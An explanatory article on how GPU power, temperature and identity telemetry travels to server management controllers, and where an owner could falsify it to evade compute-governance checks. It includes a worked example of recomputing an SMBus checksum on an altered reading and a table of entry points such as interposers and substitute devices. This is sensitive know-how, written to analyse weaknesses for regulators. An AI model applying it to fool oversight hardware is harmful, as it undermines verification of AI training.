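# Spoofing the GPU telemetry that governance controllers outside the chip rely on

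## What does a server read from a GPU from outside the chip, and why would a regulator rely on it?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of GPUs, mounted in data-center servers. A working GPU also produces telemetry, or readings that show how much power it draws, how hot and how busy it is, and which individual chip it is. Data-center staff use these readings to keep machines cool and find faulty ones. Some AI governance researchers have proposed that a regulator or treaty partner also use the readings to check whether the chips' owner is following agreed rules. Spoofing the telemetry means making the regulator or partner receive a false reading instead of the true one.

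Servers of this kind contain a second, much smaller computer, called the baseboard management controller (BMC), that manages the main one. The BMC has its own processor and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), and it works whether or not the main machine is running. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, BMCs collect temperature, power draw and fan speed, let administrators reconfigure a server remotely, and can install firmware updates while the server is off.

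The BMC reaches the GPU over a sideband link, a low-speed connection that carries management messages but none of the workload. This link is often I2C, a simple two-wire bus, or SMBus, a management standard built on I2C. Data center networks can be separated in the same way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes three separate networks for NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. One carries data between the GPUs, another connects the rack to storage and the internet, and the third exists only so that BMCs can monitor the hardware.

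A governance controller is any device or program outside the GPU die that checks or enforces rules on how someone uses the GPU. It might run on the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or replace the BMC.

### Two routes out of the GPU

An administrator can read a GPU's power draw through the operating system. On NVIDIA hardware, the request goes through the driver and a software library called NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used this route to study workload monitoring. It recorded nine values once a second, including utilization, memory use, power, temperature and clock speeds, with no measurable overhead for the work in progress. A regulator has reason to be wary of these readings, because whoever administers the operating system also administers the driver and the library, and can change what they return.

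Over the sideband route, the BMC reads telemetry directly from the GPU. The operating system never handles the data, so altering the operating system does not by itself alter the reading. This is most of the appeal of out-of-band telemetry for governance, and it is an advantage against someone who only rents the machine.

The BMC's independence from the operating system is a much smaller advantage against the server's owner, whose staff hold the BMC's passwords and install its firmware. Once a reading reaches the BMC, it is an ordinary value in a program. In OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC firmware, sensor values go onto an internal message bus, and a web server on the BMC provides them over the network on request. *Cnuas* (2026), which presents an emulator for whole racks of AI servers, runs real OpenBMC software on an emulated BMC chip and serves telemetry through the same standard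 interfaces as a physical rack. The emulator is a legitimate engineering tool, but it shows that a well-formed answer from a BMC interface is not, on its own, evidence that the reading came from a physical sensor.

### What each reading could support

Existing and recent rules on training compute create the demand for such readings. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed these regimes and the UK's voluntary one and found that they all rely on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

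*Power* looks like the natural candidate, since every operation costs energy. Training runs draw a lot of it for a long time: BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, in a figure Ansari cites. But getting from energy to operations is harder than it sounds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw of a machine as

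P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ is everything else (idle draw, cooling, data transfer). A meter gives P. The operator controls r, which depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the data sit in memory and the chip's voltage. So a little work at a high cost per operation and a lot of work at a low cost can produce exactly the same reading.

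They measure the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the worst case was 1.16. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. An A100 runs 8-bit integer operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones.) This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it sets each unknown to the value most helpful to a cheater, whether or not one schedule could reach them all. Still, a schedule that matched the energy of honest work hid at least 0.41. The bound fell as far as 0.059 only with much more information, such as the ability to re-run the declared work at an observed operating point. All of these figures assume a trusted meter, so power is weak evidence of how much computation was done even when the reading is true.

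*Temperature* adds less information. It lags behind power and depends on the cooling, so it is unsuitable for counting operations. It is still useful as a consistency check, because a GPU that reports low power and high temperature for an hour is worth investigating.

*Utilization* comes closest of the four to measuring work directly, but it is easy to misread. NVIDIA's standard figure gives the share of recent time in which the GPU was running anything, so a busy GPU may be doing little arithmetic. Multiplying busy time by peak speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 12,400 GPUs running continuously for 30 days could perform at most 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the controller read 50 percent when the true figure was 100, it would calculate a limit half as high, well under the European threshold. Physical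 sensors measure power and temperature, but the GPU computes utilization itself, so an outside controller gets the figure only if the GPU's firmware passes it on.

These readings work better in combination, and for the more modest question of whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on telemetry from 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised disguises for training, such as diluting it with inference (running a finished model) or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on disguises that were new to it. Of 20 families of disguise, 5 brought detection below 90 percent, and accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent. This is encouraging for a regulator who wants to detect large training runs. However,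 the telemetry came through the operating system, and the result holds only if the values are genuine, because the disguises changed the GPU's workload without falsifying the telemetry.

A serial number, or better a cryptographic *identity*, lets an inspector keep an inventory of chips and notice when some have gone missing, perhaps to a country under export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several schemes that depend on knowing which chip is which. One would verify a chip's location. Another would verify which accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) share a cluster, which matters because a training run can spread over thousands of them. A third is offline licensing, where a chip works only while it holds a valid permit. An external controller could enforce a cruder form of licensing, since a BMC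 can switch its server off. All of these require the identity to belong to the chip doing the work. Even a complete register of chips would not show what they are being used for.

### The proposal for a controller outside the chip

The best-developed family of proposals is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design, in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, open-source secure processor. All data going in and out of the chip passes through that processor, which can block or encrypt it. If someone opens the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys and permanently disables the chip. The system could enforce rules such as a cap on the size of a training run and a requirement to hold an unexpired license.

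Nobody can add all this to a chip that has already left the factory. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that new accelerators with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They wanted systems in place by 2027, so they also considered retrofits, in which the *guarantee processor* (their name for the component that takes measurements and checks compliance with the rules) replaces an existing part of the server.

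The BMC is one such part, and the Datacenter Secure Control Module is another. The module is a standard plug-in card that carries the server-management functions, and an operator can swap it without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne give practical reasons for choosing the module. It matters little to the accelerator's performance, so changing it causes little disruption. It already has information about the board, such as power usage, and it might be possible to configure it to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the server's main internal connection.

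They caution that because the module sits off the main data path, its readings "may be easier for an attacker to spoof". It is hard to feed false data to a component on the main data path without also spoiling the work, because the component inspects the same data the GPU needs. A component on a sideband link receives only a description of the work, which someone can change without affecting what the GPU does.

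Petrie and Aarne also warn that a retrofitted device may be easier to separate from the accelerator it is meant to watch than built-in hardware would be. Reads of the GPU's memory over PCIe pass through several components, and a sophisticated actor might falsify those reads too. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network interface controller, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster, because, unlike the BMC, it sits on a main data path. They consider the BMC the pragmatic choice when chip designers and data-center operators give little help, and accept that it is less secure and less capable.

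They are more hopeful about power, which they call difficult to falsify "without physical modifications", and they suggest using several independent sources of data so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them. I2C wires and power sensors, however, are exactly what a person with physical access can modify. How much comfort the first point gives depends on whether the measurement takes place inside a secure enclosure, as Petrie and Aarne themselves note, and a replacement BMC in an otherwise ordinary server has none. (Sensors that a regulator installs outside the owner's electronics, such as the current sensor in Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, are a separate answer to the same difficulty.)

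As of late 2026, the published literature describes no governance controller of this kind in deployment and no pilot by a regulator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in November 2026 that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware that telemetry-based verification needs "do not yet exist". They base this on earlier work by O'Gara and colleagues and by Ansari rather than on a new survey, but nothing in the newer papers contradicts it.

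The 2024 flexHEG team was building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, expressly without trying to meet all of the security requirements, and Petrie and Aarne mention one that uses high-resolution power measurements. Regulators could use a simpler source today, the chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw that cloud providers already record to bill their customers. Ansari rates that source as currently deployable, but it does not cover companies that own their hardware.

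### When the owner is the adversary

Designers of data-center management systems reasonably assumed that a server's owner wants to know its true temperature, so a false reading would mean a fault or an intruder. NVIDIA's security research on BMCs makes the same assumption. Its team examined a widely used firmware package, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits, one of which ran the attacker's code before any login. The firmware lacked memory-attack protections that are standard elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends isolating the management network, installing patches quickly and watching the logs, all of which depend on the owner to carry them out.

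A governance scheme has to drop the assumption. An owner who wants to hide a training run doesn't need any of the nine exploits, because they already have the administrator's password. They also have the building, the servers, staff who know the servers well, and years to work on the problem unobserved. Good BMC security can even help such an owner by keeping everyone else out.

Rahman and Tajdari make the same distinction. Their first kind of evader is a cloud tenant, who controls the programs on a rented GPU but not the operating system or the hardware. The second is the hardware operator, who controls the whole software stack. For the second case, they assume some hardware mechanism prevents the operator from disabling the monitoring, altering the counters or feeding synthetic telemetry to the monitor. They say software alone cannot provide this. The assumption is reasonable for a study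 of disguised workloads, but it leaves out the entire problem of spoofing.

Petrie and Aarne divide owners who might cheat into *covert* adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, and *overt* ones, who break an agreement openly and want the controls gone. A company evading domestic law is covert. Because it fears whistleblowers, it would involve few employees and tamper with few devices, perhaps ones it could report as lost. A state secretly cheating on a treaty is also covert, but it might assign hundreds of specialists and may have helped design the equipment. A state that has openly withdrawn from a treaty could assign thousands, and any method they found might work on every chip it owns. Leaving traces of tampering for an inspector to find can be enough against covert adversaries. Traces don't stop an overt adversary, so the controller has to disable the chip before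 the owner can defeat the controls.

Absolute security is not the aim in any of these cases. Petrie and Aarne ask that cheating leave most actors worse off, and Ansari proposes the nuclear inspection standard, under which tampering must be evident but need not be impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that even if nobody cheats, a high enough *perceived* chance of subversion can undermine mutual verification. States that distrust the monitoring might then demand full visibility into each other's workloads or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it.

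### Terms for checking a message

Engineers have standard tools for deciding whether to believe a message, but which ones are useful here depends on how the adversary has changed. Seven terms cover most of what follows.

- A *checksum* is a short number that anyone can compute from a message by a public formula, and it catches accidental errors. If electrical noise flips one bit and turns 400 watts into 144, the checksum no longer matches and the controller discards the reading. A person who changes the reading on purpose simply computes a new checksum.
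- A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a check value that depends on the message and also on a secret key, which sender and receiver share. Someone on the wire who changes 700 watts to 300 cannot produce the matching code without the key.
- A *digital signature* does a similar job with two keys: the sender signs with a private one, and anybody can check the result with the public one. An inspector can verify a GPU's signed report months later, yet could not have forged it.
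- A *nonce* is a number for one-time use that the receiver sends along with its question. If the signed answer must contain today's nonce, yesterday's recording of an idle GPU fails the check.
- A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. A manufacturer might certify that a certain key belongs to the GPU with a certain serial number.
- A *root of trust* is the component whose correctness everyone has to assume, because nothing beneath it can check it. A typical one is a small block of unchangeable code in the chip, which verifies the firmware's signature before letting it run.
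- *Attestation* is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the firmware it runs. The controller sends a nonce, the GPU returns it in a signed message with digital fingerprints of its firmware, and the controller compares those with the manufacturer's list.

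## How does a reading travel from the GPU to the controller, and what is checked on the way?

In manufacturers' published designs, a power reading travels from the GPU to the BMC with a checksum at most. The message isn't protected with a secret key, so the BMC can detect accidental damage but not a deliberate change. Aghera's *nvidia-gpu*, a change that NVIDIA contributed to OpenBMC in May 2025, added support for GPU power readings. It includes a test result from a GB200, a server platform that combines NVIDIA's GPUs and processors, which is enough to trace the route. The GPU was drawing 27.181 watts, so it was probably idle.

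| Stage | Form of the reading |
|---|---|
| Sensing circuit | typically a few thousandths of a volt |
| Firmware on the GPU or its board | the whole number 27,181, in milliwatts |
| Message on the link | four bytes, 2D 6A 00 00 |
| BMC software | 27.181, in watts |
| Record for outside readers | "Reading": 27.181, "ReadingUnits": "W" |

The sender may be the GPU itself or a satellite management controller, a chip on a GPU card or multi-GPU baseboard that collects readings and passes them to the BMC.

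The main public specification for this route comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote version 0.5, *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, to spare cloud companies the work of learning a new management interface for every new GPU. Operators and suppliers both want this compatibility problem solved. Version 1 has since replaced version 0.5, and Aghera cites version 1 in the first OpenBMC code for exchanging messages with NVIDIA GPUs.

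### From a current to a number

A common way to measure power is to put a very small resistor in the supply line. The current through it produces a small voltage, and a converter turns that voltage into a number. The firmware works out the current from this and multiplies it by the supply voltage. With a 12-volt supply and a resistor of a thousandth of an ohm, 27.181 watts would mean about 2.27 amps, and about 2.3 millivolts across the resistor. (These figures are only illustrative. NVIDIA's OpenBMC code begins after this stage and does not describe the GB200's circuit.)

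The firmware does the calculation with a stored value for the resistance. An error in that value shifts every reading by the same proportion. Later stages can't correct the error because they receive only the result.

A GPU's power can swing up and down many times within a second, so somebody has to choose how much to smooth the readings. OpenBMC expresses the averaging interval in seconds, and a value of 0 selects the device's default. Spinler (2018), in *wspoon*, removed the GPU power sensors from OpenBMC's software for an IBM server because the values, which came from a separate monitoring device, were close to instantaneous and showed "a lot of peaks and valleys". He told users to get the proper values from NVIDIA's command-line tool on the main machine, which reads them through the operating system. Two untampered measurements of one GPU can therefore disagree, so a governance controller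 that compares sources has to know how each one averages.

### Addresses on a two-wire bus

I2C uses one wire for a clock signal and one for data, and every device on the bus shares both. A controller begins a transaction by sending a seven-bit address, then one bit for read or write. The device with that address pulls the data wire low to acknowledge, and then the two exchange bytes. Seven bits allow 128 addresses, some of them reserved.

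For example, AMD's *I2C/SMBus Implementation and Protocol Recap* (2023) gives the address 65 in hexadecimal (101 in decimal) for Alveo accelerator cards, which carry reprogrammable chips rather than GPUs. If a BMC sends a request to that address and gets a well-formed reply, the reply shows only that something on the wires responds there. The address is in the manual and is the same for every Alveo card, so it doesn't show which card answered, or whether an Alveo card answered at all.

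The BMC takes as given which part sits at which address. This is fine for ordinary engineering, because the person who assembled the server knows the arrangement. A regulator's controller would rely on the same assumption, but the party under inspection may have assembled the machine.

SMBus adds rules to I2C about timing and the format of commands. In a simple SMBus read, the controller supplies the clock and the device puts its answer on the data wire. When the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) runs over SMBus, the BMC normally writes its request to the device instead, and the device later takes control of the bus and writes its answer back to the BMC. The device itself fills in the source address in that answer.

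### Packets and endpoint numbers

MCTP comes from DMTF, an industry standards body. The DMTF working group responsible for it sets standards for "inside the box" communication between the parts of a server's management system, according to the group's page, *PMCI*.

The same MCTP message can cross different kinds of link, including SMBus, I3C (a faster successor to I2C), USB and PCIe (DMTF, 2025). OpenBMC's power code sends its request to an MCTP endpoint number and leaves the choice of link to lower layers. The GB200 test therefore does not establish that the 27.181-watt reading crossed an SMBus, although Blocker and colleagues expect GPU cards to offer management over I2C or I3C.

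An endpoint number is even less permanent than a bus address. In version 0.5, the BMC is the "topmost bus owner" and allocates all the numbers. If a device connects two buses, the BMC gives it a pool of numbers for the devices behind it. Discovery repeats after a loss of power, a power cycle or a BMC reset, or when a device reports a change. Each packet contains the sender's and receiver's endpoint numbers, markers for the first and last packet of a message, and a sequence number, so the receiver can reassemble a long message in order.

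The BMC also has to find out what kind of device it has reached. In NVIDIA's code, it sends a device-identification request, and the device reports its own type in one byte (0 means a GPU) and its instance in another. The bus address, endpoint number and device type are enough to route a message correctly, but none of them requires the device to prove anything.

### The standard sensor message

MCTP carries packets, and other standards define what the packets mean. Sensors usually use the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM). A BMC sends a sensor's number, and the device returns a raw value and the sensor's status. Separate descriptor records explain what the raw value means. In an example from Blocker and colleagues, sensor 10 is the temperature of GPU 1 and sensor 20 is the temperature of a module that links GPUs, both in degrees Celsius. This arrangement lets a BMC manage a card that the BMC's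 programmers have never seen.

A descriptor record can also set the scale, through the formula

reading = (raw number × resolution + offset) × 10<sup>modifier</sup>

With a resolution of 1 and an offset of 0, a raw value of 27,181 becomes 27.181 if the modifier is −3 and 271.81 if it is −2. The device usually supplies both the raw number and the record for interpreting it, so a BMC that relies on them has no outside reference for the scale.

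Version 0.5 requires support for reading sensors every second. Its minimum list covers temperature, power, the card's total power, voltage regulators and health, wherever the hardware has them, but omits utilization and clock speeds. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used both, so a regulator could not move it to a BMC and expect the same accuracy from the minimum list.

More readings may become available. Version 0.5 mentions performance counters, with PLDM support as a "future direction", and the list of readings in NVIDIA's own code has grown quickly. By January 2026, OpenBMC had code for the GPU's driver version and default boost clock, and for the number of bytes sent and received by NVIDIA network adapters. These traffic counts, which reach the BMC in the same way as the power readings, might interest a regulator who wants to know whether a server is taking part in a large training run,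 since such a run has to move data between machines.

DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* (2024) also gives guidance on describing accelerators in PLDM. Blocker and colleagues listed it as work in progress, and it has since reached version 1.0.1. It is "informative", so a manufacturer can ignore it and still comply with PLDM.

### The message for 27.181 watts

NVIDIA's code uses a vendor message for power instead of PLDM. A vendor message has a format that a company defines for itself, and it is sent inside MCTP. Blocker and colleagues would prefer standard messages everywhere but call vendor messages "unavoidable", because manufacturers will always have readings that the standard does not yet cover.

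OpenBMC defines the power request as a header followed by two bytes, one for the sensor number and one for the averaging interval. The header contains NVIDIA's vendor number, a flag marking the message as a request, and the code for "get current power draw". It also contains an instance number between 0 and 31, which the BMC uses to match replies to requests. The instance number is little use as a nonce because its values soon repeat and no signature ties it to the reading.

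The reply is another header and a 32-bit whole number, in milliwatts. In hexadecimal, where A to F stand for 10 to 15, the number 27,181 is 6A2D:

6 × 4,096 + 10 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 13 = 27,181

Two hexadecimal digits make a byte, so the 32-bit field holds four bytes, 00 00 6A 2D. The order in which they travel is a matter of convention. OpenBMC decodes the field with a function called le32toh, short for "little-endian 32-bit to host", which expects the least significant byte first. The reading therefore crosses the link as 2D 6A 00 00. Software that assumed the opposite order would report about 762 kilowatts from one GPU. (The convention isn't even uniform within the message. The header code in Aghera, in *OcpMctpVdm.cpp*, puts the most significant byte of the vendor number first.)

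Other quantities have their own encodings. Temperatures are sent in 256ths of a degree, so a reading of 37.6875 °C in another published test was sent as 9,648.

Before it accepts a power reply, the decoder checks that

- the message is long enough
- the completion code means success
- the data-size field equals four bytes.

All three checks concern the reply's format, so the reply would still pass if the four bytes held 12,000 instead of 27,181. The vendor format has a flag for an optional integrity check over the whole message, but this decoder does not look for one.

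The next program, OpenBMC's *NvidiaGpuPowerSensor.cpp*, divides the number by 1,000 and publishes the result on the BMC's internal message bus. It declares a range of 0 to 5,000 watts for the sensor. In the 2025 test the upper limit was 4,294,967.295 watts, the largest 32-bit number divided by 1,000. The new limit is more sensible, but the function that handles replies doesn't check the reading against it before publishing. If a reply fails to arrive or can't be decoded, the function logs an error and leaves the previous value in place.

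The BMC publishes the final record through Redfish, DMTF's standard web interface for managing servers. A client sends a web request and receives a short structured text. In OpenBMC's published example, that text contains the sensor's name, the reading, its unit and range, and a status of "OK". It has no signature and no field for the time of the measurement. A regulator who saved the record could not show from it alone when the reading was taken or that it came from a GPU.

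Redfish normally protects this last connection with HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, in which the BMC presents a certificate and the client checks it. In the OpenBMC tests the client skipped the check, as engineers often do in a laboratory. The certificate gives a remote reader good reason to believe that the record came from a particular BMC and did not change on the network, but the BMC could have received a false number and passed it on unchanged.

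Errors can enter without an adversary. NVIDIA GPUs also report a running total of energy used, which is useful for governance because it covers the gaps between power samples. The GPU sends this total as a 64-bit number in millijoules, but a mid-2025 version of the decoder converts it with the same 32-bit function. This appears to be an ordinary bug. It would make the total restart from zero about every 4.3 million joules, or every 72 minutes at 1,000 watts. A controller that subtracted Monday's total from Tuesday's would get a figure that was far too low, even though the GPU had sent the correct totals.

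### An error check that anyone can compute

SMBus has its own checksum, called packet error checking (PEC). The sender adds one byte to the end of the transaction, and the receiver recalculates the byte and compares the two. PEC uses an eight-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a kind of long division with binary numbers.

To calculate the check byte, the sender writes the message in binary, appends eight zeros and divides by 100000111. At each step of the division, it compares the digits in pairs and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, instead of subtracting. The remainder is the check byte. The divisor is usually written as the polynomial x<sup>8</sup> + x<sup>2</sup> + x + 1, where each power of x marks the position of a 1.

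Suppose a toy message consists of a single byte that gives a GPU's power in hundreds of watts. For 700 watts the byte is 7, or 111 in binary, and the division goes like this:

```
11100000000
10000011100
-----------
 1100011100
 1000001110
-----------
  100010010
  100000111
-----------
      10101
```

The remainder 10101 is 15 in hexadecimal, so the sender transmits 07 15. Someone with access to the wire who wants the BMC to receive a reading of 300 watts changes the 7 to a 3. The same division for 3 leaves a remainder of 1001, or 09.

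| Message byte | Check byte sent | Check byte the BMC calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07 (700 watts) | 15 | 15 | accepted |
| 03 (300 watts) | 15 | 09 | rejected |
| 03 (300 watts) | 09 | 09 | accepted |

PEC is meant to catch errors like the one in the middle row, since noise that turned the 7 into a 3 would almost certainly not also turn the 15 into a 09. But someone who changes the byte on purpose can also recompute the PEC, because the calculation uses only the message and a divisor printed in the standard. The altered message then passes the check. A message authentication code would stop this change because computing it requires a secret key.

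The PEC byte covers the address and command bytes as well as the data, but all of these are visible on the bus, so an attacker who can read the bus can recompute it. Its eight bits catch every error confined to eight neighbouring bits and miss about 1 in 256 other random errors. A 32-bit checksum would miss far fewer accidental errors, but it wouldn't stop spoofing because an attacker could recompute it just as easily.

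PEC is also optional for many SMBus commands. According to AMD's manual for the Alveo cards, all the standard SMBus commands between the card's controller and the server's BMC run without it. Omitting PEC removes real protection against electrical noise but makes almost no difference against someone who can rewrite messages, so a regulator comparing hardware shouldn't count PEC as a security feature.

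NVIDIA's older management interface, the SMBus Post-Box Interface (SMBPBI), runs over the same kind of bus. The BMC writes a request to one small register and reads the answer from another, without MCTP's packets and endpoint numbers. Public documentation of SMBPBI is sparse compared with the OpenBMC code, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of checks in detail. This matters for retrofits because some GPUs already in use rely on this older interface.

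### Serial numbers and names

To keep a register of chips, a regulator needs identities as well as readings, and a BMC can get the identities from more than one source. One is the EEPROM on a GPU card, a small memory chip that keeps its contents without power. It holds a description of the card in a standard format, called FRU data after "field-replaceable unit", a part that a technician can swap on site. Version 0.5 requires at least 512 bytes of storage. The mandatory fields include the manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number, listed separately for the board and the product.

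EEPROM is electrically erasable, and the FRU requirements from Blocker and colleagues include neither write protection nor a signature. They describe the contents as "primarily immutable information", which is a fair description of how people use it, since a card's serial number has no reason to change. Each area in the format has a one-byte checksum, chosen so that all the bytes in the area add up to a multiple of 256. A person who edits the serial number can adjust that byte with simple addition.

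The EEPROM is also a separate chip from the GPU. It identifies the board it is mounted on, much like a printed label. In July 2025, Pai's *Nvidia-Gpu* added a way for OpenBMC to get a serial number and part number from the GPU itself, by MCTP message. The software retries up to three times and stores the answer as plain text. The decoder checks the length of the text but does not compare the text with the EEPROM's contents.

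An inspector could make that comparison and include the owner's purchase records. This would expose many honest mistakes, such as a repair that put the wrong card in a server. It would be weaker against an owner who wants to deceive, because serial numbers aren't secret and anyone who has handled the card can know what both sources should report. A device with a private key can give stronger evidence of its identity by signing a challenge under SPDM (the Security Protocol and Data Model), which version 0.5 also requires.

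NVIDIA's messages can also identify a GPU's place in a data center. A later version of the message definitions, in a copy hosted by Google, includes a rack identifier, a slot number within the rack and a number for the GPU's node. These would be convenient for a regulator checking which GPUs share a cluster, but they are no stronger evidence than the serial number, because they too are text or numbers that a device sent when asked.

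The sensor name in the final record, "NVIDIA GB200 GPU 0 Power 0" in the 27.181-watt example, comes from a separate source. Google's *gb200nvl gpu chassis*, a configuration file for a BMC, shows how such names can arise. The file contains a template, the software fills in an instance number, and other entries attach the resulting sensor to a particular processor and chassis. Cloud companies similarly match Redfish's location fields to physical positions in their buildings. An error in the configuration could attach a true reading to the wrong GPU, and if the owner's GPUs all do similar work, the error might go unnoticed for months.

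### Boards with several GPUs

Large AI servers often mount several GPUs on one baseboard, with fast links between them. In this design, the BMC may not communicate directly with the GPUs. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* describes baseboards with their own "accelerator management controller" (another name for a satellite management controller), which the server's BMC manages through Redfish.

Blocker and colleagues split the telemetry from such a board between two connections. Most of it goes over a network link as Redfish records. Power and temperature, which the BMC needs quickly to control fans and power supplies, also go over an I2C or I3C sideband link as MCTP and PLDM messages. On the network link, the satellite controller decodes the GPU's number and passes it through its internal software and web server before the BMC requests it. The BMC then publishes its own Redfish record based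 on the satellite controller's.

The BMC cannot inspect the bus between the GPUs and the satellite controller. If the satellite controller mislabels two GPUs or repeats an old value, the BMC receives a well-formed record that contains the error. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the firmware of both the BMC and the satellite controller. Version 0.5 requires the satellite controller to accept firmware updates through Redfish, so its firmware may change after an inspector has examined it.

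The specification also defines Redfish commands for injecting artificial memory and PCIe errors, so that operators can test how their systems handle faults. These commands do not change power readings, but a regulator who accepted fault records as an explanation for a missing GPU would want to know whether anyone had used the commands.

BMC makers test their support for GPU accelerator boards mainly for compatibility. AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU AP Data Sheet* advertises an add-on that extends the company's BMC firmware to these boards, and lists industry compliance tools and NVIDIA's validation suites among its tests. Passing these tests is good evidence that a genuine reading will arrive in the right format.

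The same GPU's power appears both in Redfish and on the sideband link, so a regulator can compare the two readings. A disagreement would be worth investigating if differences in averaging and timing don't explain it. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both values come from the same satellite controller and probably from the same sensing circuit. A false number at either point would therefore appear on both connections.

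## Where could a false reading enter, and what have experiments shown?

A false reading can enter at any stage from the current in the GPU's supply line to the software on the BMC. The point of entry determines which readings can be falsified, who could falsify them, and where an inspector would have to look.

| Point of entry | Readings affected | Access needed | Where evidence would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
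| The sensed quantity, such as the current or heat at the sensor | Power and temperature | Physical access to the board or its cooling | On the board, or in an independent meter's readings. The links carry nothing unusual. |
| GPU firmware | Everything the GPU reports, including utilization | A way to make the GPU run altered firmware, which normally takes the manufacturer's signing key or a flaw in the signature check | In the firmware's fingerprint, if the GPU's attestation covers it |
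| An interposer in the middle of the link | Every unauthenticated message on that link | Physical access once, to install it | An extra part, and different traffic on its two sides |
| A substitute device at the GPU's address | Everything the BMC requests from that address | Physical access, and enough knowledge of the protocol to answer every request | The real GPU stops answering on the link. A perfect imitation might leave no other digital trace. |
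| Programmable logic or a satellite controller on a modified baseboard | Readings from every GPU on the board | Influence over the board's design or manufacture, or permission to update its firmware | In the controller's firmware, in differences from a reference board, and on the bus between the controller and the GPUs |
| The BMC | Every reading in the server, with its name and status | An administrator's password, or a flaw that makes one unnecessary | In the BMC's storage and memory. The sideband link still carries the true reading. |

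A reading is true until it reaches the point where it is falsified, and every copy made beyond that point is false. If a program on the BMC changes a 700-watt reading to 300, the sideband link still carries 700, and a recording of the link would expose the change. If an interposer makes the change, a recorder next to the BMC stores 300 and one next to the GPU stores 700. If someone has altered the current that reaches the sensor, no message contains the true figure, and only a separate measurement could reveal it.

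In *SentryBus*, an August 2026 preprint about sensors on an I2C bus, More, Batista and colleagues consider four places where evidence of manipulation might appear: the wires between the sensor and an interposer, the wires between the interposer and the host (the processor that reads the sensor), the host's memory, and the final telemetry. They argue that a single detection rate would mean little, because the same monitor can easily catch one kind of manipulation and be unable to detect another.

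An interposer could mislead a BMC by altering its request to the GPU. A BMC's request for a GPU's power includes an averaging interval. If the interposer changed that interval, the GPU would accurately report its average power, but over the wrong period. The BMC's side of the link would show the correct request and a well-formed reply, and only the GPU's side would show the alteration. A monitor next to the BMC would have to infer the change from readings that looked unusually smooth or jumpy.

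### Why a device attached in parallel can't replace a reply

A device that only shares the wires of an I2C bus can't reliably change a reading, although attaching one is easier than cutting the bus and putting a device in the middle. Devices send a 0 by pulling the data wire low and a 1 by releasing it, and the wire goes high only if no device is pulling it low. A second device can therefore change a 1 to a 0 while the GPU is sending, but not a 0 to a 1.

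In the toy message, one byte gives the power in hundreds of watts. In binary, 700 watts is 111 and 300 watts is 011, so a parallel device could change 700 to 300 by pulling the wire low for one bit. But if the GPU were drawing 800 watts, which is 1000 in binary, the device could only change the value to zero. An owner can't use this method to give the BMC a steady reading of 300 watts, because the possible values depend on the number the GPU is sending.

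Packet error checking (PEC) happens to make spoofing harder for a parallel device, which can change 1s to 0s but not 0s to 1s. The device could turn 7 into any of the seven lower values, but it would also have to produce the matching check byte, which it could do only for zero. For example, the check byte for 7 is 00010101 and the check byte for 3 is 00001001, which has a 1 where the original has a 0. PEC doesn't stop an interposer, which can simply recompute the check byte.

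The GPU may also detect the interference. When it sends its own reply under MCTP, I2C requires it to stop if it has released the data wire and finds the wire low. It can then send the reply again. More and colleagues rule out reliable replacement because of the electrical conflict with the genuine sensor. To change a reply while keeping its address, length and timing, an attacker must keep the genuine reply from reaching the host.

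A device connected to the bus in parallel can still corrupt messages. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023), a study of server motherboards, suggests using this ability for defense, with a small chip that listens to the bus and pulls it low before a dangerous command is complete. Corrupted replies show up as errors and gaps. OpenBMC's power function keeps the previous value after a failed reply, so a governance controller should treat that value as missing.

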